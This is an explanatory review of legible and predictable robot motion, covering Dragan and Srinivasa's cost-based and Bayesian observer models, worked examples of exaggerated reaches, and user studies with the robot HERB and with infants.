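# Legible and predictable robot motion as an implicit user preference

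## What people infer from a moving robot

A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once they know the robot's goal. It is legible if the observer can work out the goal early in the movement. Both properties matter most when a person and a robot work together on a task, because the person has to act on what they think the robot is about to do.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), volunteers filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a cup, and the volunteer fetched the ingredients from colour-coded bins. The right bin depended on which cup the robot was fetching, which the volunteer had to infer from the arm's movement. Each round had four orders. In the first, the cups stood well apart, so a direct reach soon showed which one the robot was going for. In the third, the two remaining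 cups stood further back and close together, so early in the reach the arm could have been going for either. The volunteer then had to lose time waiting to be sure or guess and risk making the wrong tea.

The robot's *trajectory* is the path of its configurations (roughly, the positions of all its joints) over time, from a start to a goal. The *observer* is the person who watches the robot and draws conclusions from its movement. The *candidate goals* are the goals the observer thinks the robot might be pursuing, such as the two cups in the third tea order. *Ambiguity* is how well the direct path to the true goal also fits another candidate goal.

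Dragan and colleagues compared three kinds of motion. *Functional motion* reaches the goal and avoids collisions, without regard to an observer. Most research on motion planning aims at this, and it is enough for a robot working alone. A common method samples arm positions at random and joins them into a growing tree until a branch connects to the goal. The resulting motion may twist the arm through strange poses. If two cups stand side by side, the arm can seem to be reaching for the left one until the very end, when it takes the right one. *Predictable motion* matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. For a reach across a table, that is a smooth and direct movement. *Legible motion* lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. To reach for the right cup, a legible arm swings further to the right than it needs to. Such a deliberate departure from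 the direct path is called *exaggeration*.

Photographs from the experiment show how volunteers react at the same moment in the robot's reach. A volunteer facing the functional arm leans back and waits, one facing the predictable arm is also still waiting, and one facing the legible arm has already started on the tea.

### Why expected movement is not always clear movement

"Predictable" and "legible" are easy to confuse because in everyday speech both mean something like "clear". Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with as little effort as possible, and a friend who opened it would expect that, so the writing is predictable but possibly unreadable. They write a letter more carefully because somebody else has to read it, which makes it legible,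 though the same careful writing would look odd in a diary. The friend might be frustrated to receive a letter in diary handwriting, according to Robohub's plain-language account of the research, *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014).

Roboticists used to treat legible and predictable motion as the same thing. Dragan and Srinivasa cite Alami and colleagues (2006), Beetz and colleagues (2010) and Kruse and colleagues (2012), who assumed that a robot moving as people expect will automatically make its intentions clear. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2013) went further and included both expected motion and clear intentions in their definition of legibility.

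Predictable motion is also legible when only one goal could explain it, because an observer who recognises the movement then knows the goal. With the tea cups far apart, the direct reach is both predictable and legible. A predictable movement becomes less legible when a second goal explains it equally well, as often happens on a cluttered table. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formally distinguished the two properties, and its experiments supported the prediction that they can contradict each other.

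One accepted way to make a robot more legible was to make it more predictable, for example by having it learn from human demonstrations. In an ambiguous scene, this can make the robot less legible, because the better it copies the expected reach, the longer the observer has to wait to infer its goal.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) treats predictability and legibility as separate parts of what makes a robot's behaviour intelligible. It gives examples of robots that do their task correctly but still leave people guessing. An assistive arm carrying a cup, for instance, may not reveal whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. A robot's goal can also be obvious while its jitter or sudden replanning violates what people expect.

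Legible motion also takes extra time and energy because the robot makes a detour. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, argue that it is redundant when the goal is already easy to tell. For example, an arm reaching for the only cup on a table doesn't need to swing wide to show its goal.

### Two inferences and the assumption behind them

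The distinction comes from psychology. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) describe two inferences that people make about each other's actions, one from action to goal and the other from goal to action. Someone who sees a friend pottering in the kitchen and concludes that she is making coffee has inferred her goal from her actions. They then use that goal to predict that she will fetch water, heat it and put coffee in a cup. People alternate between the two inferences. If the friend reaches for the tea bags, the observer concludes that she is making tea instead.

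Legible motion helps an observer who has seen part of a trajectory infer the robot's goal. Motion is predictable when it matches the path that an observer who already knows the goal expects.

Neither inference has a unique answer. Someone who wants coffee can get it in countless ways, including by planting a coffee bush in the garden. In the other direction, a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Csibra and Gergely call these inverse problems because the evidence alone doesn't settle them, so the observer has to make an assumption. People do the same when they assume that light comes from above to judge whether a surface bulges or dips. That assumption is usually right, but when it is wrong they misperceive the surface.

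A strong candidate for how people interpret actions is the *principle of rational action*, which says that people expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal, given the obstacles in its way. When they see only part of a path, they also use this expectation to infer the goal, by looking for one that would make the path efficient. This is why a robot can signal its goal by exaggerating its motion. An arm that bends to the right would be taking a wasteful route to the left-hand cup, so the observer rules that cup out. Slightly paradoxically, the legible robot departs from the efficient path while relying on the observer's belief that it wouldn't depart from it by much.

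Csibra and Gergely discuss two other ways people might interpret actions. An observer might remember what an action led to last time, or imagine what they would want in the agent's place. Memory helps little with an unfamiliar movement, and imagining oneself in the agent's place works badly when the agent is a machine with a different body. Reasoning from efficiency requires neither familiarity nor a similar body, so it is the natural starting point for robots. It does require some knowledge of the agent's constraints, because an observer who can't tell which way an elbow joint bends may mistake a necessary detour for a meaningful one.

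Much of the evidence for the principle comes from infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. Gergely (2003), in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes the best-known experiment. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed the small circle making the same jump in one scene and going straight across in another. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the familiar movement, as if it no longer made sense.

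A control condition tested whether infants simply find straight lines normal. The barrier stood behind the small circle from the beginning, so it blocked nothing, but the circle jumped anyway. These infants later looked equally long at both scenes. They had not seen the circle move efficiently, so they had no particular expectation about how it would move.

Later studies support and extend these findings. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent chose the less efficient of two ways to reach the same goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, found that after an agent had reached two goals equally often, infants expected it to prefer the one it had worked harder for. Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, showed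 32 infants aged 14 months animated agents working together. The infants looked longer when the agents' combined effort was wasteful, even though each agent was efficient on its own. This result may be relevant to the tea orders, since a robot that takes a longer path so that its partner can start sooner may make the pair more efficient. But a study of infants watching cartoons can't show whether adults judge robots by this standard.

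Most of this seems to carry over from people to machines, but not all of it. Csibra and Gergely cite studies in which infants applied the principle to robots, puppets and plain geometric shapes. But according to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions* (2024), infants look ahead to the target of a human hand from about seven months, and to the target of a mechanical claw only some months later. Gaze carries over less well. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (2024) reports that 12-month-olds follow a humanoid robot's gaze but, unlike with a human, don't expect to find an object where it is looking.

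Two further findings bear on how much a robot can exaggerate its movements to signal a goal. First, people can add to their list of candidate goals as they watch. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, whose work *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) reviews, found that when a movement headed straight for a place participants might not have thought of, they took that place to be a goal. Second, studies collected in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016) suggest that infants of 7 to 12 months may not see an inefficient movement as aimed at a goal at all. This evidence comes from infants, but a robot that exaggerates too much plausibly runs the same risk with adults.

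### Robots that learn to move by imitation

In the tea experiment, a planner computed the robot's path, and the researchers could program it to take the observer into account. Many current robots instead run a *visuomotor policy*, a learned function that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into actions. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) divides such a policy into an encoder, which extracts useful information from the images, and a second part that outputs the next actions.

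Developers usually train a robot's policy by *imitation learning*, which *PRISM* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to robot manipulation. People record demonstrations of a task, often by steering the robot remotely. Developers split each recording into pairs of a camera image and the action that went with it, then adjust the policy until its actions differ as little as possible from the recorded ones. The default starting point is now a vision-language-action model, a large model of images and text adapted to output robot actions.

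The policy is trained to match demonstrations, and its training objective has no term for an observer, so it will move legibly only to the extent that the demonstrations lead it to. This is also hard to check by inspecting the policy. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, notes that learned policies provide weak guarantees about what will happen and why.

An *implicit preference* is something a user wants from the robot's behaviour but does not state in the instruction or the task reward. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, give the example of a robot that has learned from many operators and often picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle. The user wants the chips whole, so the robot should hold the bag by its edges, but the instruction "Pick up the chips" allows either grasp. Teaching the robot the difference is laborious. In their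 experiments, collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task took about a day.

Standard tests would not catch the problem, since a crushed bag still counts as picked up. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, observe that existing benchmarks mostly measure task success. They built one that scores preferences separately. They define a preference as a constraint on how the robot reaches a goal, rather than a change of goal. Current policies did poorly at following preferences they had not been trained on, even when the prompt stated them. The benchmark covers only preferences that people can put into words and a program can score, and leaves out those a robot would have to infer from past interaction.

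Readable movement is a harder case than the chips. After the first crushed bag, the chip buyer can explain what they want in one sentence, and they want it whether or not anyone is watching. A tea-shop volunteer would have to ask for something like "swing to the right, but only if the cups are close together and I don't yet know which one you want". Hardly anyone would think to ask for that. They would just hesitate, and perhaps like the robot a little less. Do users want readable movement even though they never ask for it, and do robots that learn from demonstrations provide it?

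## Predictable motion: matching what the observer expects

To move predictably, a robot must estimate the path that an observer who knows its goal would expect. Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the robot could base this estimate on the principle of rational action. If people expect an efficient route, the robot can score every possible trajectory by how inefficient it would seem to the observer, then choose the one with the lowest score.

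This number is the *expected cost* $C$: the quantity, such as path length, that the observer assumes the robot is keeping low. If $\xi$ stands for a trajectory, the most predictable one from a start $S$ to a goal $G$ is

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi \text{ from } S \text{ to } G} C[\xi].$$

$C$ models the observer's beliefs, so it can include anything they have expectations about, such as how the robot will hold its arm or where it will look. Every trajectory also gets a predictability score:

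$$\text{Predictability}[\xi] = \exp(-C[\xi]).$$

A trajectory with zero cost would score 1. Each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7, so the score approaches 0 but never reaches it.

### From cost to probability

The score comes from a model of how likely the observer thinks each trajectory is. The model allows for paths other than the most efficient one. Assuming that the observer expects only that path would be simpler, but it would imply that even a slight deviation surprises them completely, which Dragan and Srinivasa point out is implausible.

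Dragan, in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), her doctoral thesis, derives the exponential form. Suppose the observer has only a rough idea of how costly the robot's path will be, so that the average cost they expect is some number $K$. Many probability distributions have this average. One of them puts all the probability on two strange paths whose costs happen to average out to $K$, but an observer would need a reason to single out those two. The *principle of maximum entropy* avoids such unfounded commitments by choosing the most spread-out distribution that still has the right average:

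$$\max_P \int -P[\xi]\log P[\xi]\,d\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C[\xi]] = K.$$

The solution is $P[\xi] \propto \exp(-\lambda C[\xi])$, where $\lambda$ depends on $K$. If $K$ is the lowest possible cost, the observer is certain that the robot will take the best path. As $K$ rises, the observer assigns more probability to worse paths. Dragan absorbs $\lambda$ into $C$, which gives the score above.

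Under this model, paths with the same cost are equally likely, and a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises but never reaches zero. This is a reasonable default for someone who knows only the average cost, but it isn't based on measurements of how much different movements surprise people.

### Why the usual cost gives a direct reach

The model leaves open what $C$ is. Dragan's running example is half the integral of squared velocity:

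$$C[\xi] = \frac{1}{2}\int \lVert\dot\xi(t)\rVert^2\,dt.$$

Suppose a hand has one second to reach a cup one metre away. If it moves in a straight line at a steady speed, this cost is 0.5. If it follows the same line at 0.5 metres per second for the first half-second and 1.5 for the second, the cost rises to 0.625, because squaring the speed adds more in the fast half than it removes in the slow half. If it moves steadily but takes a path 20% longer, the cost is 0.72. The calculus of variations shows that, in general, the lowest-cost trajectory has zero acceleration, so it is a straight line at constant speed.

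The scores for these three reaches are about 0.61, 0.54 and 0.49. Even the best possible reach scores well below 1, and measuring in centimetres would change all three, so the scores are only useful for comparing paths to the same goal.

Path length is another common choice, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still gives it as the typical example. Path length also favours a straight line but ignores timing. A robot that moved straight towards the cup but stopped halfway for ten seconds would still take the shortest possible path, though it would surely puzzle anyone watching.

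The effect of smaller differences in timing is less clear. Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2019), in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, had 38 people tidy up cups with a wheeled robot. On some trips the robot sped up and slowed down in the usual mechanical way, and on others it started and stopped gently, as animated characters do. Participants' ratings of the robot's safety, intelligence and likeability did not differ significantly between the two, but none of these ratings directly measured predictability. Schulz and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people clicked through still frames of a moving robot at their own pace. These participants spent longest on frames where the robot was slowing down, which suggests they found this part harder to predict.

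For a robot arm, "straight" needs a careful definition, because a trajectory usually lists the angles of all the joints, and a straight line through those angles may move the hand along a curve. Planners also commonly add a penalty for passing close to obstacles, since an observer would expect the robot to keep clear of them.

### What people expected of HERB

An efficient robot is predictable only if it is efficient by the observer's standard. For example, an arm might save energy by doing most of a reach with its shoulder, but look very odd to someone who expects it to reach as a person would.

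The 2013 study tested whether the simple cost function matched people's expectations. The researchers recruited 432 people online and used videos of a dot on a screen, a human, and HERB, a two-armed robot on a mobile base. Each character reached for one of two objects that stood close together. For each character, the researchers designed a direct path, which had the higher predictability score, and a path that swung out to the right, which had the higher legibility score. HERB's direct path had a predictability score of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the other path. The researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos, and they cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't use gaze to guess the target.

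Participants in one half of the study saw a character in its starting position and drew the path they expected it to take to the goal. They then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each one matched. (In the other half, different people guessed the goal from the videos, and the paths that swung out helped them.)

Overall, participants rated the direct paths 0.8 points higher. This small effect accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings and differed a lot between characters. For the dot, people drew straight lines and clearly preferred the direct path. They drew straight lines for the human too, and Dragan and Srinivasa count this as a second success, but the p-value they print for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.

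For HERB, the prediction failed. Some people drew straight lines, while others drew paths that looked more like the one that swung out. They rated that path as at least as expected as the direct one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five people without a technical background to describe how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five described a different movement or gave a different reason for it:

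- HERB would reach from the right because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object.
- HERB would reach from the right because it would be more careful than a human.
- HERB was too stiff to reach straight for the object, so it would move one joint at a time, along two straight segments.
- HERB would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- HERB would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

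These are mostly beliefs about HERB's body and what it can do. The five people may well have all expected HERB to move efficiently but disagreed about what was efficient for a machine with that hand and those joints. A dot has no hand or joints to disagree about, and everyone knows how a human arm works.

The result therefore counts against this particular $C$ rather than against the idea that people expect low-cost motion. That idea is hard to refute, because for any path someone draws, one can invent a cost that the path minimises. It becomes testable once researchers fix $C$ in advance, as they did here.

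In an online follow-up, Dragan first showed 16 people a video of HERB reaching directly for an object in a different place. They then watched the two original videos and chose the one that better matched their expectations. This time about 70% chose the direct path. Dragan reports a p-value of 0.025, which fits 22 out of 32 choices, so each person may have chosen twice. If each person had chosen only once, 11 of 16 choosing the direct path would not have been significant. Still, the study suggests that a single example can correct some mistaken ideas about how a robot's joints work.

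### Learning what this observer expects

If expectations differ between people, a robot could learn them from the person it works with. One method, *inverse optimal control*, searches for an objective function that would make a person's demonstrated paths optimal. Dragan notes that this works for robots with few joints, such as wheeled ones, but takes too much computation for arms like HERB's.

As a less demanding alternative, Dragan had the robot keep the shape of a demonstrated movement and adapt it to new start and end points. People can adapt the same movement in different ways, so the robot learned from further examples how to adapt it. She tested this with nine demonstrations of HERB pointing at a board, using up to six for training and three for testing. The learned method reproduced the test demonstrations more closely than a standard one. But closeness to a demonstration is a proxy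 for predictability, and she did not ask observers in this test whether the motion matched what they expected.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose dropping the "convenient but restrictive" assumption that the robot and the observer share a cost function. They define predictability as how probable the completed path is under a model of human expectations, given the goal and the situation, measured as the average log-probability per step. Researchers would fit this model to movements that people choose or endorse for the robot. They could refine it with records of when people step in to correct the robot, so that paths likely to prompt a correction count as less expected.

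The older score is a special case of the new definition. If the probability of a path is proportional to $\exp(-C)$, its log-probability is $-C$ plus a constant that is the same for every path to that goal. The new definition also works when nobody can write down $C$. Its weakness is that a person may endorse a movement they would never have predicted, and Pagliarani and colleagues accept that the estimates need checking against people's own reports of surprise.

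### Teaching people what to expect

The follow-up with HERB points to a different solution, leaving the robot's motion unchanged and letting people get used to it. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how far this *familiarisation* can go.

The researchers made the learning task as easy as they could. Twenty-five people recruited online watched videos of HERB reaching for a bottle with its right arm. The bottle could stand at any of 15 grid points spaced 15 cm apart, and participants saw 13 reaches, ordered from simple to complex. The researchers told them to try to learn how the robot moves. The planner used the squared-velocity cost with a penalty for obstacles, so HERB's motion was consistent, unlike that of many learned policies.

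Participants took the same test before and after watching the examples. In each of six situations, they imagined and described how HERB would reach for the bottle. They then watched three videos and picked the one that matched their expectation, or said that none did. Only one video showed the path HERB would take, and the three paths differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or elbow. Participants never learned which answers were right.

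Participants picked the real path 62% of the time before the examples and 77% afterwards, against 33% for a random choice among the three paths. They did best, at 84%, in situations that had appeared among the examples, but did not improve in the two bottle positions the researchers had held back. They rated their confidence in predicting HERB's motion at 5.8 out of 7, though they were still wrong almost a quarter of the time.

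The second experiment used less natural motion, where *natural* means predictable without familiarisation. The researchers changed the cost function to penalise moving the wrist more than moving the shoulder, which is the opposite of how people reach. A new group started at 34% accuracy, about as good as guessing, and reached 48%.

The examples therefore helped about as much as before, by 14 percentage points rather than 15, but people started much lower and never caught up. Their old expectations seem to have persisted. When the test also offered HERB's more natural path, 48% chose it after the training and only 43% chose the path the examples should have taught them to expect. That extra option also makes the comparison between the two experiments slightly unfair, since the second group often had a more tempting wrong answer.

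The group that watched 21 examples of the unnatural motion did no better than the group that watched 13, and the group that watched 29 did worse. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people who see many examples may form a general but less accurate idea of the motion and forget the individual examples, though they don't rule out chance.

*Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) suggests a different way of teaching, based on a theory of classroom learning in which repetition is only the first step. It treats the familiarisation study as an example of that step. Learners then need contrast, which here would mean also seeing movements that the robot would not make. This might help people who still expect a natural reach after watching many unnatural ones.

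These experiments may also overstate the gains. Taking the first test could have prompted people to look out for the situations they would face again, and no group took both tests without seeing the examples in between.

In a last experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real HERB as they could while feeling confident that the arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the example videos, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, although their stated comfort, already 6.5 out of 7, hardly changed. Their average position was close to the actual safe distance, but half of them now stood too close: five of the eight who had watched the natural motion and three of the eight who had watched the unnatural motion.

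Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much. The study had only sixteen participants, too few to establish this, and the effect on over-trust narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants also had to use what they had learned from videos to judge distances beside a real arm, so some may have misjudged the distance rather than trusted the robot too much.

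## Legible motion: revealing the goal early

A robot that moves predictably estimates which path the observer expects, while one that moves legibly has to estimate which goal the observer would name if the movement stopped partway. Estimating that goal requires an *observer model*, a model of how a person infers goals from the robot's movement. Dragan and Srinivasa propose one that reuses the expected cost $C$, so that a goal seems more likely if the path so far would be an efficient way to reach it.

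### Inferring a goal from part of a path

Suppose the robot started at $S$ and has now reached $Q$. If $\xi_{S\to Q}$ stands for the path so far, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate goal $G$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G).$$

$P(G)$ is the *prior*, how likely the observer thought goal $G$ was before the robot moved. If the observer has no reason to favour one goal, all the priors are equal. The other term is how likely the robot would be to begin this way if it were heading for $G$.

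To calculate that term, imagine every path the robot could take from $S$ to $G$, each with a probability proportional to $\exp(-C)$, as in the model of predictability. Some of these paths begin with the movement the observer has just seen. The term is their share of the total:

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G) = \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}])\int \exp(-C[\xi_{Q\to G}])\,d\xi_{Q\to G}}{\int \exp(-C[\xi_{S\to G}])\,d\xi_{S\to G}}.$$

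The cost so far stands outside the integral because the model assumes that the two parts of a path contribute separately to its probability.

Adding up all possible paths is impractical for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and Srinivasa use a shortcut called Laplace's method. It treats the cost as a quadratic function around the cheapest path. Each integral then equals a constant times $\exp(-\text{cost of the cheapest path})$. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from $Q$. The constants are the same for every goal and drop out, which leaves

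$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}.$$

Dividing by the sum over all candidate goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The numerator of the fraction depends on the lowest cost of a trip to $G$ that includes the movement so far, and the denominator depends on the lowest cost of any trip from the start to $G$. If going to $G$ through $Q$ is a big detour, the fraction is small and $G$ is an unlikely goal.

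The cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot is heading for, so it cancels when the goals are compared. This leaves $V_G(S) - V_G(Q)$, the progress the robot has made towards each goal. Because only the robot's current position matters, an arm that loops around before arriving at $Q$ gives the same probabilities as one that goes straight there, although a real observer might well remember the loop.

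*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* uses a related quantity, the "information potential" $-\log P(g^* \mid x)$, where $g^*$ is the true goal and $x$ is what the observer sees at that moment. The potential is low where the goal is easy to tell and high where another goal is also plausible.

### Scoring a whole trajectory

The formula gives a probability at each moment. To score a whole trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa take a weighted average of the probability of the true goal $G^*$:

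$$\text{Legibility}[\xi] = \frac{2}{T^2}\int_0^T (T-t)\,P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the duration of the movement. The weight $f(t)=T-t$ falls steadily from $T$ at the start to 0 at the end, because early information is worth more. Dividing by the total weight, $T^2/2$, keeps the score between 0 and 1. By the time the hand has closed around a cup, nobody needs help guessing which cup it wanted.

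Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, includes legibility among the input features that describe a robot arm's motion in a model that learns from people's corrections.

A small example shows how the score works. A hand starts at $(0,0)$ and reaches for an object at $(1,4)$. A second object stands at $(-1,4)$. The cost is path length, so $V_G$ is just the straight-line distance to $G$, and the observer initially thinks both goals equally likely. (Laplace's method is rougher for path length than for squared velocity, but the arithmetic is easier to follow.)

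Halfway along the direct path, the hand is at $(0.5, 2)$. It is 2.06 units from the true goal and 2.50 from the other one. Both were 4.12 units away at the start, so the hand has made 2.06 units of progress towards the true goal and 1.62 towards the other. The probability of the true goal is therefore

$$\frac{e^{2.06}}{e^{2.06}+e^{1.62}} \approx 0.61.$$

The table gives the same calculation at three moments for the direct path and for a wide path that swings out to the right.

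| Share of time elapsed | Weight | Direct path | Probability of true goal | Wide path | Probability of true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | (0.25, 1) | 0.54 | (1, 1) | 0.65 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | (0.5, 2) | 0.61 | (1.25, 2) | 0.73 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | (0.75, 3) | 0.73 | (1.2, 3) | 0.80 |

The weighted averages are about 0.59 for the direct path and 0.70 for the wide one. The wide path is about 8% longer (4.47 units, compared with 4.12), but the observer is 65% sure of the goal after a quarter of the movement. On the direct path, the observer reaches that level about 60% of the way through.

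The example also shows that a more legible path can be less predictable. Under the same cost function, the wide path's predictability score is about 29% lower than the direct path's.

Part of the wide path's advantage comes from speed, because the hand covers more ground in the first quarter than in any other. At a steady speed, the hand would reach each of the three points slightly later, and the score would be about 0.68.

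Neither path makes the observer certain. Even when the hand arrives at the true goal, the model gives that goal a probability of only 0.88, because the other object is two units away and the hand could still move on to it. A person would presumably be more certain.

### How exaggeration emerges

The score rates a given path. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa also use it to find new paths by *gradient ascent*. The planner starts with the direct path, stored as a list of points. It calculates how a small shift of each point would change the score, moves the points slightly to raise it, and repeats.

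With a true goal $R$ and one other goal $O$, the effect of shifting a point $q$ is

$$\nabla P_R(q) = P_R\,(1-P_R)\,\left[\nabla V_O(q) - \nabla V_R(q)\right].$$

The expression in brackets gives the direction of the shift. The probability of the true goal rises fastest when the point moves to raise the cost of reaching the other goal and lower the cost of reaching the true one. With the squared-velocity cost, this direction is the same everywhere and runs from the other goal towards the true one, which is straight to the right in the example above.

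The factor in front scales the push. It is 0.25 when the observer is undecided and 0.09 when they are 90% sure, so the planner gains most where the goal is still unclear. The planner multiplies each push by the time weight $f(t)$, which is larger for early points, then spreads the change along the rest of the path so that the path bends smoothly while its ends stay fixed.

As a result, the hand swings wide of the wrong object before it comes in to the right one. Exaggeration is one of the twelve principles of animation, and some roboticists had already built such principles into robot motion manually. In Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, exaggeration follows from maximising the probability that the observer picks the right goal, with no explicit rule for it. This score doesn't limit how far the motion is exaggerated, so the planner needs a separate limit.

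Each step of the ascent requires $V_G$ for every candidate goal. For squared velocity, $V_G$ has an exact formula, and Dragan and Srinivasa report that the optimisation runs in real time even for a whole arm. Once $C$ includes obstacles, $V_G$ usually has no such formula, so the planner has to approximate it. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the approximation only needs to be good enough to produce legible motion. It could ignore whole components of $C$, and so be quite inaccurate, with little effect on which path comes out best.

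Gradient ascent can also get stuck on a path that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall, so different starting paths can lead to different results. The direct path is a natural place to start, but the search can get stuck from there too, even with a simple cost function.

### What changes the most legible path

Moving the goals closer together makes a scene more ambiguous. If the two objects in the example stood at $(0.5,4)$ and $(-0.5,4)$, the direct path's score would fall from 0.59 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Dragan and Srinivasa compared two such scenes after 1,000 steps of optimisation, and the planner exaggerated the motion more when the goals were closer together.

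The score also depends on the size of the scene. If every distance in the example were halved, the direct path would score about 0.55, because the robot would have made less progress towards either goal and switching goals would add less distance. A short reach therefore needs more exaggeration than a long one of the same shape. The designer also has to decide how much an extra centimetre should count. An observer who expects the robot to be very efficient can infer a lot about its goal from a slight bend.

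When three objects stand in a row, a robot reaching for the middle one can't make its goal clearer by swinging wide. Suppose the objects are at $(-1,4)$, $(0,4)$ and $(1,4)$. Halfway along the direct path to the middle object, at $(0,2)$, the model gives that object a probability of 0.36. If the hand shifts 0.3 units to the right, that probability falls slightly and the right-hand object becomes the most likely goal. The direct path is already the most legible, but an observer watching it can do little better than guess among the three, because crowding limits how much motion can reveal.

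Obstacles affect the score because $C$ penalizes passing close to them. In an example by Dragan and Srinivasa, the legible path still went much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, to show that the robot was heading for the goal on the right. A legible arm keeps away from the other goals rather than from everything, as a cautious arm would, even if that takes it towards something it could hit. The planner therefore needs a separate safeguard against collisions.

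The time weighting determines how early in the path the exaggeration comes. In the two-object example, half of the wide path's advantage comes from the first of the three moments, compared with about a third if the weights were equal. A designer might choose a steeper weighting if the person has to decide quickly, or a flatter one if they may look up at any point during the reach.

Finally, the observer may expect a particular goal before the robot moves. If they initially think the left-hand object is twice as likely as the true goal, the true goal has a probability of only 0.44 halfway along the direct path, so they would still guess the wrong object. On the wide path it would be 0.57. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that priors could also reflect what people think a robot is capable of. For example, someone who doubts that the gripper can hold a glass will be slow to conclude that it is reaching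 for one.

### Testing whether people guess sooner

The online study with 432 people tested Dragan and colleagues' prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. In the half that measured legibility, each participant watched one video of the dot, HERB or the human. They stopped the video as soon as they knew which of the two objects the character was reaching for, and then named the object. The target was always the further object, on the right.

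Dragan and Srinivasa combined the speed and accuracy of participants' answers into one score. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored higher the earlier it came. The paths designed to be legible averaged 6.75, and the predictable ones averaged 5.73. Someone who stopped the video at a random moment and guessed would average 2.5, so participants were clearly using the movement in both cases.

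The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.019$) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores ($\eta^2 = .02$). For HERB, at least, the legible and predictable paths differed little to begin with, with legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost for each observer.

Scoring every wrong answer as 0 also treats people who guessed wrong as if they would never change their minds, although everyone would know the goal by the end of the video. A second analysis therefore estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, rising from 50% at the start to 100% at the end. This chance was higher for the legible paths throughout.

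The advantage of legible motion looked large for the dot and HERB and smaller for the human. Participants who watched the human's legible reach were usually right, but they took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa think people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them less confident. This explanation is tentative because the differences between characters were not statistically significant.

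Legibility and predictability conflict only if one path is more legible and the other more expected. The results for the dot fit this pattern well. The results for the human fit it less clearly, because the advantage was weaker and the p-value in the other half of the study is doubtful. The results for HERB don't fit it, because people found the legible path, which swung out, at least as expected as the direct one.

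Dragan and Srinivasa wanted only to show that conflicting paths exist, which takes just one clear case. Their study can't show how often conflicts occur in practice, since each character performed only two paths in a single scene. The researchers also slowed the videos so that differences in reaction time would matter less. During a real reach, people would have less time to use an early hint.

### Checking the score against other movements

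Most tests of a legibility score compare a path that the score favours with one that it doesn't. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that this is weak evidence of how well the score rates the other paths a robot might take. They designed a set of movements by hand, asked people to guess the goals, and checked ten published scores against those guesses.

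In the first test, a robot arm reached for one of three coloured objects along eight different paths, including one meant to be confusing. The 640 participants, about 80 per path, each watched the first quarter of a movement, then the first half, three quarters and all of it, and guessed the goal each time. The correlations between the scores and the share of correct guesses were mostly around 0.5 in magnitude.

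That is a moderate result, and part of it would be expected from any score that rises as the hand approaches its goal, because people generally guess better as they see more of a movement. Several other scores correlated negatively with people's guesses because they subtracted points for longer paths, which penalised the longer clips that people found easiest.

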